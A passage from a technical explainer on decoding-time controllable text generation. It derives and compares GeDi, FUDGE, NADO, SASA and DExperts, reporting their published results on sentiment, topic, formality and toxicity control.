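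This would be correct behaviour if the guide were perfectly calibrated, since a text certain to end up positive needs no steering. But small errors in the guide's probabilities add up over dozens of tokens, so the near-certainty is often false. Taking the $t$-th root replaces the total log-odds with the average per token. The class probability of the sentence is then about 0.62 and stays there however long the text continues in the same way.

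### Control weakens as the text grows

The root has a cost that Krause and colleagues don't discuss. The derivation below isn't in their paper, but it follows directly from their equation. Let $S$ be the log of the ratio between the two running likelihoods, and let $r(v)$ be the log of the ratio between the guide's two probabilities for token $v$. The class probability $p$ and the token's weight $w$ before rescaling are

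$$p(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S + r(v))/t}}, \qquad \log w(v) = \log P(v \mid x_{<t}) + \omega \log p(v).$$

Differentiating with respect to the token's own log-ratio gives

$$\frac{\partial \log w(v)}{\partial r(v)} = \frac{\omega\,(1 - p(v))}{t}.$$

If how strongly a token suggests the wanted class changes slightly, its log-weight changes by about $\omega(1-p)/t$ times as much. With $\omega$ fixed, this effect is inversely proportional to the length of the text.

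When the prefix favours neither class, the guide multiplies the odds of "amazing" over "awful" by $9^{\omega/t}$ at position $t$. For $\omega = 30$, this factor is 729 at position 10, 9 at position 30, 1.9 at position 100 and 1.3 at position 250. The guidance is therefore as strong as plain Bayes' rule in the table at position 30, and weaker after that.

This also explains why the published values of $\omega$ look so large. Krause and colleagues set $\omega$ to 30 for sentiment, 150 for topics, and, for reducing toxicity, 30 with GPT-2 and 90 with GPT-3. Without the root, exponents this large would overwhelm the base model whenever the class was in doubt.

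Some later methods deliberately vary the strength of control by position. According to the 2024 survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, CAT-PAW uses a small regulator to adjust the control signal at each position, which reduces the incoherence and repetition that come with strong control.

### The filter

The filter in the sixth step works like nucleus sampling, but it ranks tokens by class probability. It keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose total probability, after reweighting, is at least $1 - \rho$, and sets the probability of all others to zero. Krause and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.7 for sentiment and 0.8 for toxicity and topics, so the filter can discard up to 70% or 80% of the probability.

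This filter is severe. In the table at $\omega = 1$, "amazing" has the highest class probability and a reweighted probability of 0.24. With $\rho = 0.8$, the list needs a total probability of only 0.2, so the filter keeps "amazing" alone and removes "okay", which had a probability of 0.53. "Amazing" is then certain to be chosen, although the base model would have chosen it one time in ten.

Unlike the exponent's effect, the ranking's effect doesn't weaken as the text grows, because taking a root changes the class probabilities but not their order. The filter therefore favours the same tokens at position 250 as at position 10. The filter probably provides much of the control in long texts.

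Krause and colleagues tested the exponent and the filter separately, tuning each version to a similar perplexity. They then used a classifier to measure how often the text had the right sentiment or was toxic.

| Version | Right sentiment | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent and filter | 96% | 8% |
| Exponent only | 86% | 13% |
| Filter only | 95% | 24% |
| Small recurrent classifier, with exponent and filter | 73% | 18% |

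For sentiment, the filter alone did almost as well as the full method, while the exponent alone did worse, even at $\omega = 600$. For toxicity, the exponent mattered more. The last row replaces the guide with a recurrent network small enough to run on every candidate token. The results were weaker, which suggests that GeDi benefits from a more capable guide as well as from needing only two passes.

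### What the first version did differently

The preprint, *GeDi* (2020), trained the guide partly as a classifier. Its loss was a mixture

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_g + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_d,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token and $\mathcal{L}_d$ penalizes the guide for assigning a text to the wrong class by Bayes' rule. The class probability also had a learned scale $\alpha$, which multiplied the average log-odds, and a learned bias $b_c$ for each class.

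The 2021 version dropped all of this. It trains the guide only to predict the next token, uses no scale or bias, and balances the classes in the training data. Salesforce had said the mixed loss made the guides significantly better classifiers, but the final results show that GeDi can work well without it. Figures in the blog post, such as a fall in average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a three-point scale, come from the first version and don't match those in the final paper.

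### From film reviews to books

In the final version of the paper, Krause and colleagues made each guide by fine-tuning a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on labelled text, which took less than a day on one GPU. The base model was usually GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

For sentiment, the guide was trained on IMDb film reviews, and the test prompts were 50 book chapter openings. Three annotators rated each continuation from 1 to 5 for how positive, book-like and fluent it was. Every model in the table always picks its most probable token, with a repetition penalty. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for positive steering and the second for negative.

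| Model | Positivity, steered positive | Positivity, steered negative | Book-like | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unguided | 3.16 | 3.16 | 4.45 | 4.35 |
| GeDi | 3.73 | 2.15 | 4.18 / 4.21 | 4.43 / 4.06 |
| PPLM | 3.70 | 2.57 | 4.31 / 4.31 | 4.37 / 4.21 |
| The guide writing by itself | 3.13 | 2.30 | 3.18 / 2.70 | 3.83 / 3.68 |
| CTRL | 2.85 | 2.87 | 3.76 / 3.59 | 3.99 / 4.07 |

The fourth row is the best evidence for the cancellation argument. Here the model that GeDi uses as a guide generates the text itself, and annotators thought that 61% of its texts resembled film reviews. After a scene in which a woman called Tracy welcomes visitors to her office, its continuation with the positive code praised "a great film about two young women". When the model only guided GPT-2 XL, fewer than 5% of the texts resembled film reviews. With negative steering, the office scene continued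 and Tracy snapped at her visitors. CTRL's codes for good and bad Amazon reviews gave no measurable control over the sentiment of book text.

GeDi's advantage over PPLM is less clear, apart from its speed. An automatic classifier detected the intended sentiment in 96% of GeDi's texts and 76% to 78% of PPLM's. But the annotators rated the two about equally positive under positive steering, so the classifier's scores exaggerated the difference. They rated GeDi's negative texts as more negative than PPLM's. With nucleus sampling, GeDi beat PPLM under both positive and negative steering. Negative steering also lowered GeDi's fluency from 4.35 to 4.06.

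### Toxicity

To reduce toxicity, Krause and colleagues trained a guide on Jigsaw's labelled comments, with "clean" and "dirty" as the two codes. They tested it on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,054 of which were themselves toxic, and scored the continuations with the Perspective API. Each model wrote ten continuations per prompt with nucleus sampling, of which only the most toxic counted, and one with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

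In a separate test, annotators judged continuations of 100 "trigger" prompts. A toxicity classifier rated these prompts harmless, but they often led GPT-2 XL to write toxic text.

| Model | Decoding | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxic by human rating, trigger prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Nucleus | 0.98 | 0.25 | 49% |
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi | Nucleus | 0.89 | 0.04 | 16% |
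| GPT-2 XL with PPLM | Nucleus | 0.94 | 0.15 | 30% |
| GPT-2 XL | Greedy | 0.79 | 0.05 | 60% |
| GPT-2 XL with GeDi | Greedy | 0.67 | 0.01 | 27% |
| GPT-2 XL with PPLM | Greedy | 0.71 | 0.02 | 28% |
| The guide writing by itself | Greedy | 0.83 | 0.10 | 37% |
| GPT-3 | Greedy | 0.79 | 0.05 | 57% |
| GPT-3 with GeDi | Greedy | 0.69 | 0.01 | 21% |

GeDi reduced toxicity much more after harmless openings than after toxic ones. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in ten fell from 25% to 4% after harmless openings, but only from 98% to 89% after toxic ones. Because these figures count the worst of ten continuations, they could understate the improvement in the typical text. That improvement can't have been dramatic, though, because 67% of toxic openings still led to toxic text when GeDi produced a single greedy continuation for each.

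GeDi succeeded in some cases. In an example from Salesforce, GPT-2 by itself continued "You should just kill" with "yourself". With an early version of GeDi, it instead wrote about how to assign players to sports teams with a spreadsheet, which is harmless but has little to do with the opening.

On trigger prompts, human raters judged the text from both base models to be much less toxic with GeDi, and fluency hardly changed. GeDi clearly beat PPLM under nucleus sampling, but the two performed about the same under greedy decoding. The prompts may have favoured GeDi somewhat. Krause and colleagues picked those that led to the most toxic text according to a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments, and GeDi's guide was trained on the same kind of comments.

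When the guide generated text by itself, Perspective rated its "clean" text as more toxic than ordinary GPT-2 XL's, but the annotators rated it as less toxic on the trigger prompts. Perspective's scores may be high because the guide learned to write like an online commenter, and even civil comments may resemble abuse more than most web text does.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was available only through OpenAI's API, which returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. GeDi could reweight these and had to give all others a probability of zero. Krause and colleagues raised $\omega$ to 90 to compensate. The toxicity rating still fell from 57% to 21%, although the guide was about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. PPLM couldn't be used in this test because it needs the model's hidden states and gradients.

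### Topics outside the training data

With more than two classes, each class needs an opposite, so Krause and colleagues turned every topic into a yes-or-no question. They trained the guide on news articles, each preceded half the time by the code "true" and the name of its topic, and half the time by "false" and the name of a wrong topic. To steer toward science, GeDi compares the guide's probabilities after "true science" with those after "false science".

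Because the topic is an ordinary word, the user can choose one that was never a topic in training. The guide starts as a pretrained GPT-2, so it already has some representation of the word's meaning. To test this, Krause and colleagues trained four guides on a set of news articles with four topics, leaving a different topic out of each guide's training. They then used a classifier to measure how often the generated text was on topic.

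| Topic | GPT-2 XL, unguided | GeDi, topic in training | GeDi, topic left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 22% | 72% | 30% |
| Sports | 6% | 91% | 62% |
| Business | 4% | 55% | 36% |
| Science | 68% | 83% | 84% |

The results for sports and business show generalization, since GPT-2 XL almost never wrote about either without guidance. The improvement for world news was small, perhaps because the word "world" is a vague description of what such articles contain. GeDi also steered text toward subjects that were not topics in the news data, such as fire and history. The history sample included the claim that Richard II was descended from Henry VIII, who was born almost a century after Richard's death. The guide scores only how well a text fits the topic, so the method does not discourage factual errors like this one.

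### An independent test in 2026

In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran 12 published methods on the same four sets of openings. They used each method's original settings and averaged the results of three classifiers, because a single classifier can be misleading. Most methods did worse than their original papers had reported.

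GeDi controlled both sentiment and topic fairly well. Its text had the right sentiment 91.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for PPLM. The 91.2% is the average of the three classifiers' scores, which were 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%. Control was almost perfect for negative sentiment and less reliable for positive sentiment. On topics, GeDi scored 84.0% and PPLM 72.1%.

Lorandi and Belz also tested Llama 2 70B Chat, a chat model from 2023, by describing the task in a prompt. It reached 90.7% on sentiment, about the same as GeDi, but only 55.6% on topics. The topic comparison favours GeDi because its guide and all three topic classifiers were trained on the same collection of news articles, while Llama 2 had to infer what labels such as "World" meant in that collection. Newer chat models may also follow such instructions better, so these results don't show how GeDi compares with prompting today.

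GeDi's weak point was fluency, which Lorandi and Belz measured with a version of perplexity that corrects for rare words. It ranked near the bottom for both sentiment and topics. Its text also had the highest share of distinct word pairs and triples in both tests, and because varied text is harder to predict, this may explain part of the low fluency score. Annotators in the 2021 experiments had seen little loss of fluency except under negative steering, but Lorandi and Belz did not have people rate the texts.

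## FUDGE: predicting whether the finished text will have the property

GeDi gets its class probability indirectly, by comparing how likely the text so far is under each of two labels. FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) trains a classifier, the *attribute predictor*, to output the probability directly. Given an unfinished text, it estimates the probability that the finished text will have the attribute.

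### Labelling every prefix

The training data start as finished texts, each labeled 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Yang and Klein cut each text after every token and give each resulting prefix the finished text's label. If the attribute is formality, a formal letter of 100 tokens becomes 100 training examples labeled 1, including the one that contains only the letter's first word, "I".

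The prefix "I" also begins many informal texts, and in those examples its label is 0. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is lowest when the prediction for a prefix equals the share of its examples labeled 1. In the earlier two-branch example, about 500 of 1,000 texts from the base model begin with A, and about 450 of those are acceptable. The best prediction for the prefix "A" is therefore 0.9, which is the factor that Bayes' rule requires. The predictor doesn't have to generate endings, because the training texts already contain them.

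The predictor can be much smaller than the base model. Yang and Klein used LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, typically with three layers of 300 units. The only structural requirement is that the predictor splits text into the same tokens as the base model.

### The decoding step

To write one token, FUDGE does the following:

1. It runs the base model on the prefix and keeps the 200 most probable tokens.
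2. It appends each of these candidates to the prefix in turn and runs the predictor on the result, which gives $\log P(a \mid x_{<t}, v)$ for each candidate $v$.
3. It adds this number to the candidate's logit.
4. It turns the new logits into probabilities with the softmax function and samples a token.

Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so this is Bayes' rule restricted to 200 candidates. Suppose the text so far is "Do you", and the base model gives "want" a probability of 0.3 and "prefer" 0.1 (these numbers are made up). If the predictor gives the finished text a 20% chance of being formal after "want" and a 90% chance after "prefer", the products are 0.06 and 0.09, so "prefer" becomes 1.5 times as likely as "want".

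FUDGE could steer harder by multiplying the predictor's log-probability by a constant, as GeDi does with its exponent. Yang and Klein chose not to do this for couplets and translation because the output would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

### Adding several predictors

To control several attributes $a_1, \dots, a_k$ at once, FUDGE trains a predictor for each and adds all of their log-probabilities to the logit:

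$$\ell'(v) = \ell(v) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(a_j \mid x_{<t}, v).$$

The sum is correct if the attributes are *conditionally independent* given the prefix, which for two attributes means that

$$P(a_1, a_2 \mid x_{<t}, v) = P(a_1 \mid x_{<t}, v)\,P(a_2 \mid x_{<t}, v).$$

Given the prefix, learning that the finished text will have one attribute doesn't change the probability that it will have the other.

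This assumption can fail badly. Suppose a reply should be both formal and brief, and the base model is equally likely to open with A or B. After A, half of the endings are formal and brief, and the other half are neither. After B, half are formal but long, and the other half are brief but casual. Both predictors return 0.5 for both openings, so each opening gets a combined factor of 0.25 and the program picks A and B equally often. Exact conditioning would always choose A, because no reply that opens with B is both formal and brief.

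A single predictor for "formal and brief" would avoid the problem, since its correct outputs are 0.5 for A and 0 for B. But training one requires enough texts with both attributes. Yang and Klein's training texts for the couplet task contained essentially no correct couplets, so a joint predictor would have had almost nothing to learn from. Separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence endings could each learn from texts that had only one of these properties.

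*ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) tested FUDGE on controlling two attributes in dialogue, using a small chat model with 176 million parameters. With one predictor for emotion, 77.0% of the replies expressed the right emotion. Adding a second predictor for the type of reply (such as a question or a promise) lowered this to 66.2%. Dependence between the attributes is probably not the whole explanation, because two related methods that also multiply attribute probabilities, Director and DASC, lost no accuracy on emotion.

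The team's own method varies the guidance strength from token to token. It raises both the base model's distribution and the predictor's to a power

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + H},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution in question. A confident distribution gets an exponent close to 2 and an uncertain one an exponent closer to 1. Grammatical words such as "of" therefore stay mostly under the base model's control, since it tends to be sure of them. This raised FUDGE's accuracy on emotion from 77.0% to 81.0%, but with two predictors it hardly helped (66.2% to 66.4%). The benefit also shrank on a larger model. For Director it was 2.9 points on the small chat model and 0.2 points on Llama 2 7B.

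### Couplets

Yang and Klein's couplet task gives the program the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and asks it to write the second. A rule-based checker accepts that line if it has ten syllables with every second one stressed, rhymes with the first line and ends a sentence. The three predictors, for meter, rhyme and sentence endings, learned from 10 million texts written by GPT-2 Medium, the base model. The rhyme and sentence-ending predictors also receive the number of syllables left in the line, so they can learn that a rhyming word is useful at the tenth syllable but not at the eighth.

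One result shows how this helps with planning. To rhyme with "fear", FUDGE wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Writing "clear" straight after "That's" would have made sense, but the line would have ended two syllables early. Adding "pretty" made "clear" the tenth syllable.

The table gives the main results for couplets and the topic task described below. The fine-tuned model is a class-conditional language model trained on the same GPT-2 texts.

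| Method | Share of correct couplets | Perplexity, couplets | Related topic words per text | Perplexity, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 37.1 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium | 0.21 | 55.8 | 0.28 | 24.9 |
| PPLM | 0 | 60.8 | 0.48 | 43.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 70.9 | 0.59 | 40.7 |

FUDGE completed twice as many couplets as the fine-tuned model, but its lines had the highest perplexity. A grammar classifier also rated them slightly worse than the base model's (0.44 against 0.52). Shakespeare's own second lines passed the checker only 45% of the time, mainly because it rejects loose rhymes, archaic pronunciations and words missing from its dictionary.

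A system can write correct couplets without FUDGE. Yang and Klein note that Hafez, an earlier poetry system, could have had a perfect score because it blocks any word that would break the metre or rhyme. Blocking works only when a program can detect violations word by word. The couplet task is a good test of FUDGE's predictors because the checker is exact, but FUDGE is meant for attributes like formality, which no single word determines.

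### Topics

In the topic task, the user describes a topic with a list of words. FUDGE's predictor takes a prefix and one word $w$ from the list and estimates whether $w$ will appear later in the text. Requiring all $N$ words to appear would be absurd, so Yang and Klein add

$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log P(w_j \mid x_{<t}, v)$$

to each logit, with $\lambda = 4$. On average, this has the same effect on the logits as picking four words from the list at random and requiring those. Treating the words as independent is a rough approximation, as Yang and Klein acknowledge, since words from one topic tend to appear together.

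For the "related topic words" in the table, Yang and Klein found a word close in meaning to each word on the list. They then counted how many of these related words appeared in an 80-token text, so a program that only repeated the list would score zero. FUDGE's score of 0.59 is the average count per text, not a success rate.

The difference from PPLM on this measure is modest ($p = 0.04$), but human judges saw a larger one. In direct comparisons, they marked 74% of FUDGE's texts and 45% of PPLM's as on topic, and rated FUDGE's slightly more fluent (4.16 against 4.05 out of 5). PPLM ran without its selection step here.

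A simpler baseline adds a fixed bonus to the logit of every listed word. It scored only 0.14, below the unguided model, and often got stuck repeating the list. FUDGE also raises the probability of words that lead up to a listed one. On the topic of space, it wrote about "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth", where "Earth" was on the list but "ship" wasn't. Increasing the guidance strength to $\lambda = 8$ raised FUDGE's score to 0.76, but also raised perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

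The fine-tuned model's low score is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general. The model learned from GPT-2's output, which is more repetitive than human writing, and Yang and Klein suspect the training amplified the repetition. A model fine-tuned on well-written texts about each topic might have done much better.

### Formal translation

For the third task, the base model translated transcripts of informal Spanish conversations into English, and FUDGE steered it toward formal English. BLEU measured translation quality on a scale from 0 to 100, based on the word sequences that the translations shared with reference translations. The references left out the speakers' hesitations and false starts. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each translation was formal.

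FUDGE raised BLEU from 16.98 to 17.96 and average formality from 0.45 to 0.51. When the base model had first been fine-tuned on transcripts of this kind, FUDGE barely changed BLEU (22.03 to 22.18) but raised formality from 0.41 to 0.48. Many of the changes affected only punctuation or capitalization. Others removed hesitations, turning "Ah, in my, in England, for example" into "Ah, in England, for example".

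The alternative was to translate the text, then have a second model rewrite the translation in a formal style. This raised formality to 0.96, but BLEU fell to 7.87 because the rewriting lost much of the meaning. FUDGE's result is better for someone who needs a translation, despite its smaller gain in formality.

The formality predictor reads only the English text, so FUDGE has to assume that formality is independent of what the Spanish speaker meant. This assumption is doubtful for an insult or a joke, which may have no formal translation that keeps the meaning.

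### Whose endings the predictor averages over

FUDGE can't guarantee that its output has the attribute, because the predictor is an approximation. It also can't choose a token outside the base model's top 200, however well that token would suit the attribute. Yang and Klein tested this limit on the topic task and found scores of 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400. Going from 200 to 400 doubled the predictor's work but raised the score only slightly, though the limit could matter more for attributes that depend on rare words.

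A predictor learns how texts in its training data tend to end, but Bayes' rule requires probabilities based on how the base model would end them. For couplets and topics, the predictors learned from text generated by GPT-2, the base model, so the two were the same. The formality predictor learned from human-written sentences about entertainment and music, so its probabilities describe how those sentences end rather than how the translation model would continue.

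GeDi has the same weakness, because even a perfect guide averages over the endings of its training texts, such as film reviews. If GeDi's guide and FUDGE's predictor learned perfectly from the same labelled texts, they would produce the same class probabilities. In practice, the methods differ mainly in that GeDi scores the whole vocabulary in two passes, while FUDGE can use any classifier that accepts prefixes.

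The balance of the training labels also affects the guidance. Krause and colleagues trained GeDi's guides on equal amounts of text from both classes, but Bayes' rule requires the rate at which the base model produces the attribute. Suppose a text ends up with the attribute 1% of the time after token A and 4% of the time after token B, and the base model picks each token equally often. Exact conditioning then favours B by 4 to 1. A predictor trained on balanced classes would give probabilities of about 0.28 and 0.62, which favours B by only 2.2 to 1. Yang and Klein left the labels for their metre predictor unbalanced and guessed that balancing would have improved it. Balancing may have helped the training, but it would also have weakened the guidance.

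### NADO: learning from the base model's own samples

*Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) introduces NADO, which always trains the predictor on the base model's own output. The base model writes many texts, and an *oracle*, which is any program or classifier that checks whether a finished text has the attribute, labels them, so nobody has to label text by hand. The predictor then learns from all their prefixes, as in FUDGE. NADO's predictor also returns a value for every possible next token in one pass, so decoding doesn't need a list of candidates.

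Let $R(x_{<t})$ be the predictor's estimate of the probability of success from a prefix. The true probabilities satisfy a consistency condition:

$$R(x_{<t}) = \sum_v P(v \mid x_{<t})\,R(x_{<t}, v).$$

The chance of success before choosing a token is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In the two-branch example, $0.5 = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1$. A trained predictor may violate this rule, so NADO's loss penalizes violations.

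Meng and colleagues prove that the condition keeps errors from building up. If every estimate is within a factor $\delta$ of the true value, the KL divergence between the target distribution and NADO's output for a text of $L$ tokens is less than $(2L + 2)\ln\delta$ in general, but less than $2\ln\delta$ if the estimates are consistent. With errors of up to 10% and 50 tokens, these limits are 9.7 and 0.19. Consistent estimates produce probabilities that already sum to 1, so the estimates for intermediate prefixes cancel as before, and only the first and last remain. If the program has to rescale at every step, each rescaling can add an error. In practice nobody can check that every estimate is within 10%, so the proof shows why consistency helps but doesn't guarantee the bound for any particular predictor.

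If the base model almost never produces text with the property, nearly all the labels are 0 and the predictor learns very little. In that case, NADO uses a partly trained predictor to guide the base model toward more successes. The training loss weights each resulting text by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the guided model, which corrects for sampling from the guided model.

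Meng and colleagues tested NADO on the same formal translation task, with the same base model and a formality classifier from FUDGE as the oracle. NADO scored 20.84 on BLEU and 0.54 on formality, compared with 17.96 and 0.51 for FUDGE. They attribute the improvement to training on the base model's own samples. That is plausible, but NADO's predictor also had two advantages over FUDGE's. It takes the Spanish sentence as input, and it was trained on translations of the same kind of conversation.

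NADO was also tested on CommonGen, where a model has to write a sensible sentence that includes a set of given words. The base models were versions of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned for the task. One received the words as input and used 87.0% of them, which NADO raised to 97.1%. Another never saw the words and used 8.5% of them by chance. With NADO it used 96.1%, so the predictor alone can supply nearly all of the control. That result needed a warm-up phase, in which the predictor learned directly from successful sentences. The warm-up alone reached 79.7%.

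Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *DiNADO*, pointed out that this warm-up can't teach the network the right scale, because multiplying all of NADO's estimates by the same constant doesn't change the next-token probabilities. They also found that the training signal nearly disappears for rare attributes. In one version of their method, the network outputs only the relative values of the next tokens, which sum to 1. The program then calculates the scale from the previous position so that the consistency condition holds exactly, without a penalty. Another version builds the same correction into the base model's weights, which makes it a training-time method.

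### SASA: a boundary inside the base model

Self-disciplined Autoregressive Sampling (SASA) needs no separate predictor network. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, ran about two million of Jigsaw's labelled comments through the base model and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each. They then calculated the average for toxic comments, $\mu_2$, and for the rest, $\mu_1$, along with the spread $\Sigma$ around these averages. If both groups follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread, the best boundary between them is flat, and a formula gives it directly:

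$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_1 + \mu_2}{2}.$$

During generation, SASA measures how far each candidate token would put the text on the non-toxic side of the boundary. If $g(x_{<t}, v)$ is the hidden state after adding token $v$, this *margin* is

$$m(v) = \frac{w^{\top}\big(g(x_{<t}, v) - b\big)}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

SASA applies the softmax function to the margins, multiplies the results by a guidance strength $\beta$ and adds them to the logits. The softmax values sum to 1 over all candidate tokens, so most of them are small. This is probably why Ko and colleagues use values of $\beta$ as high as 500.

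Unlike FUDGE, SASA learns its boundary from whole comments rather than from prefixes that carry the finished text's label, so it classifies the text so far as if it were complete. This is the mistake in the two-branch example, although the hidden states may partly make up for it, since the base model uses them to predict what comes next. Ko and colleagues prove that SASA's rule makes the optimal trade-off at a single token between a high softmax value and a small KL divergence from the base model, but the proof doesn't cover whole texts.

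SASA nevertheless reduced toxicity a great deal. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, a base model from 2023, on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The "challenging" prompts reliably led older models to write toxic text. RAD is a competing method that uses a separate reward model. Both methods ran at $\beta = 500$.

| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, challenging prompts | Perplexity |
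|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.190 | 5.14 | 0.974 | 5.28 |
| RAD | 0.027 | 6.41 | 0.499 | 7.33 |
| SASA | 0.021 | 7.59 | 0.447 | 7.20 |

SASA and RAD gave similar results, though on non-toxic prompts SASA's output was slightly less toxic and had higher perplexity. But SASA doesn't run a second model, and decoding took 3.1 hours, compared with 5.6 for RAD and 2.9 without guidance. Even so, nearly half of the challenging prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25. Also banning 403 offensive words reduced the average maximum toxicity from 0.43 to 0.18 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7.

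On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from 2024, SASA lowered the toxicity probability on challenging prompts from 0.892 to 0.171. Ko and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model's hidden states more informative about toxicity. These scores may somewhat overstate SASA's effect, because SASA derives its boundary from Jigsaw's comments and Jigsaw's Perspective API also scores the output.

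### FUDGE on a larger chat model

In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) used FUDGE to keep a model's Japanese simple enough for beginners. Their base model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model about 200 times the size of GPT-2 Medium. For the predictor, they fine-tuned a small language model on prefixes of Japanese sentences, labelled with one of five difficulty levels. It scores the base model's top 50 candidates for the next token.

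Instead of adding the predictor's score $s(v)$ to the logit, they take a weighted average of the two:

$$\ell'(v) = \lambda\,s(v) + (1 - \lambda)\,\ell(v).$$

They used $\lambda = 0.8$ with human learners, which is the same as using FUDGE with a guidance strength of 4 and then sampling at a temperature of 5. A temperature that high would normally produce nonsense, but the limit of 50 candidates probably kept the text readable, as the team also suspected. Above $\lambda = 0.9$, fluency fell sharply.

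Six students of Japanese talked to four versions of the chatbot and reported after each reply whether they had understood it.

| Method | Replies understood | Naturalness (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 39.4% | 5.67 |
| Detailed prompt with examples | 58.3% | 6.50 |
| Best of five replies | 58.3% | 7.50 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 7.33 |

With only 36 replies per method, the exact percentages are uncertain. The difference was smaller in a larger automatic test where a second model played the student, with 14.4% of words above the target level for the detailed prompt and 13.3% for FUDGE at the same setting. But the prompted versions drifted back toward difficult Japanese as the conversation continued, while FUDGE stayed at about the same level, presumably because it intervenes at every token.

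The predictor worked even though it was trained on web text rather than Qwen's own replies. This mismatch may matter less for difficulty than for other attributes, because hard words are visible as soon as they appear, so the predictor has less to guess about the rest of the text. Jin and colleagues couldn't test FUDGE on GPT-4, because the method needs the full distribution over next tokens.

FUDGE also remains in use as a baseline. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) still reports results for FUDGE on GPT-2 Medium.

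## Reweighting by the ratio of two language models

GeDi converts its guide's two probabilities for each token into a class probability. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap et al., 2021) skips this conversion and uses two separate models, an *expert* trained on text with the wanted attribute and an *anti-expert* trained on text with the unwanted one. It multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's. The expert and anti-expert can be much smaller than the base model.

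### The formula

Let $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ be the logits that the base model, the expert and the anti-expert compute for the same prefix. DExperts samples the next token from

$$\tilde P(v \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)_v \;\propto\; P(v \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^+(v \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(v \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the guidance strength. At $\alpha = 2$, a token that the expert finds twice as likely as the anti-expert does gets four times its original weight.

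Before combining the logits, the program keeps only the smallest set of tokens that makes up 90% of the base model's probability, so the expert and anti-expert can only reweight tokens that already fit the context. Without this cut, the ratio could promote nonsense. If the expert gives an odd token a probability of one in a million and the anti-expert gives it one in a billion, the ratio is 1,000, and at $\alpha = 2$ the token's weight rises a millionfold. GeDi's filter instead keeps the tokens with the highest class probability, even if the base model gives them low probability.

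### Odds instead of probabilities

A little algebra shows how DExperts relates to GeDi. Suppose GeDi's guide supplies $P^+$ and $P^-$ through its two control codes. Let $r(v)$ be the log of their ratio for token $v$, and let $S$ be the log of the ratio for the whole prefix. Leaving out the root that GeDi takes, the class probability $p(v)$ satisfies

$$\frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} = e^{S}\,e^{r(v)}.$$

The factor $e^S$ is the same for every candidate, so it disappears when the program rescales the probabilities. The weights before rescaling are therefore

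$$\text{GeDi: } P(v \mid x_{<t})\;p(v)^{\omega} \qquad\qquad \text{DExperts: } P(v \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

DExperts uses the *odds* of the wanted class where GeDi uses its probability. The two are almost equal when the wanted class is unlikely, but the odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. Suppose one candidate would bring the class probability to 0.99 and another to 0.999. With an exponent of 1, GeDi weights them almost equally, while DExperts uses odds of 99 and 999 and so favours the second by about ten to one.

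Because the prefix drops out, DExperts avoids the near-certainty that led Krause and colleagues to add the root, and its control doesn't weaken as the text grows. In the earlier example with the prefix "The party was", DExperts multiplies the odds of "amazing" over "awful" by $9^2 = 81$ at every position. GeDi with $\omega = 30$ is equally strong at position 15 and weaker after that.

The drawback is that DExperts doesn't follow Bayes' rule, even with perfect guides. In the two-branch example, a perfect expert would give A a probability of 0.9 and a perfect anti-expert would give it 0.1. Exact conditioning picks A 90% of the time, but DExperts picks it 98.8% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.98% at $\alpha = 2$. When a text is almost certain to turn out acceptable, Bayes' rule barely changes the base model's probabilities, while DExperts keeps shifting them.

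### The detoxification test

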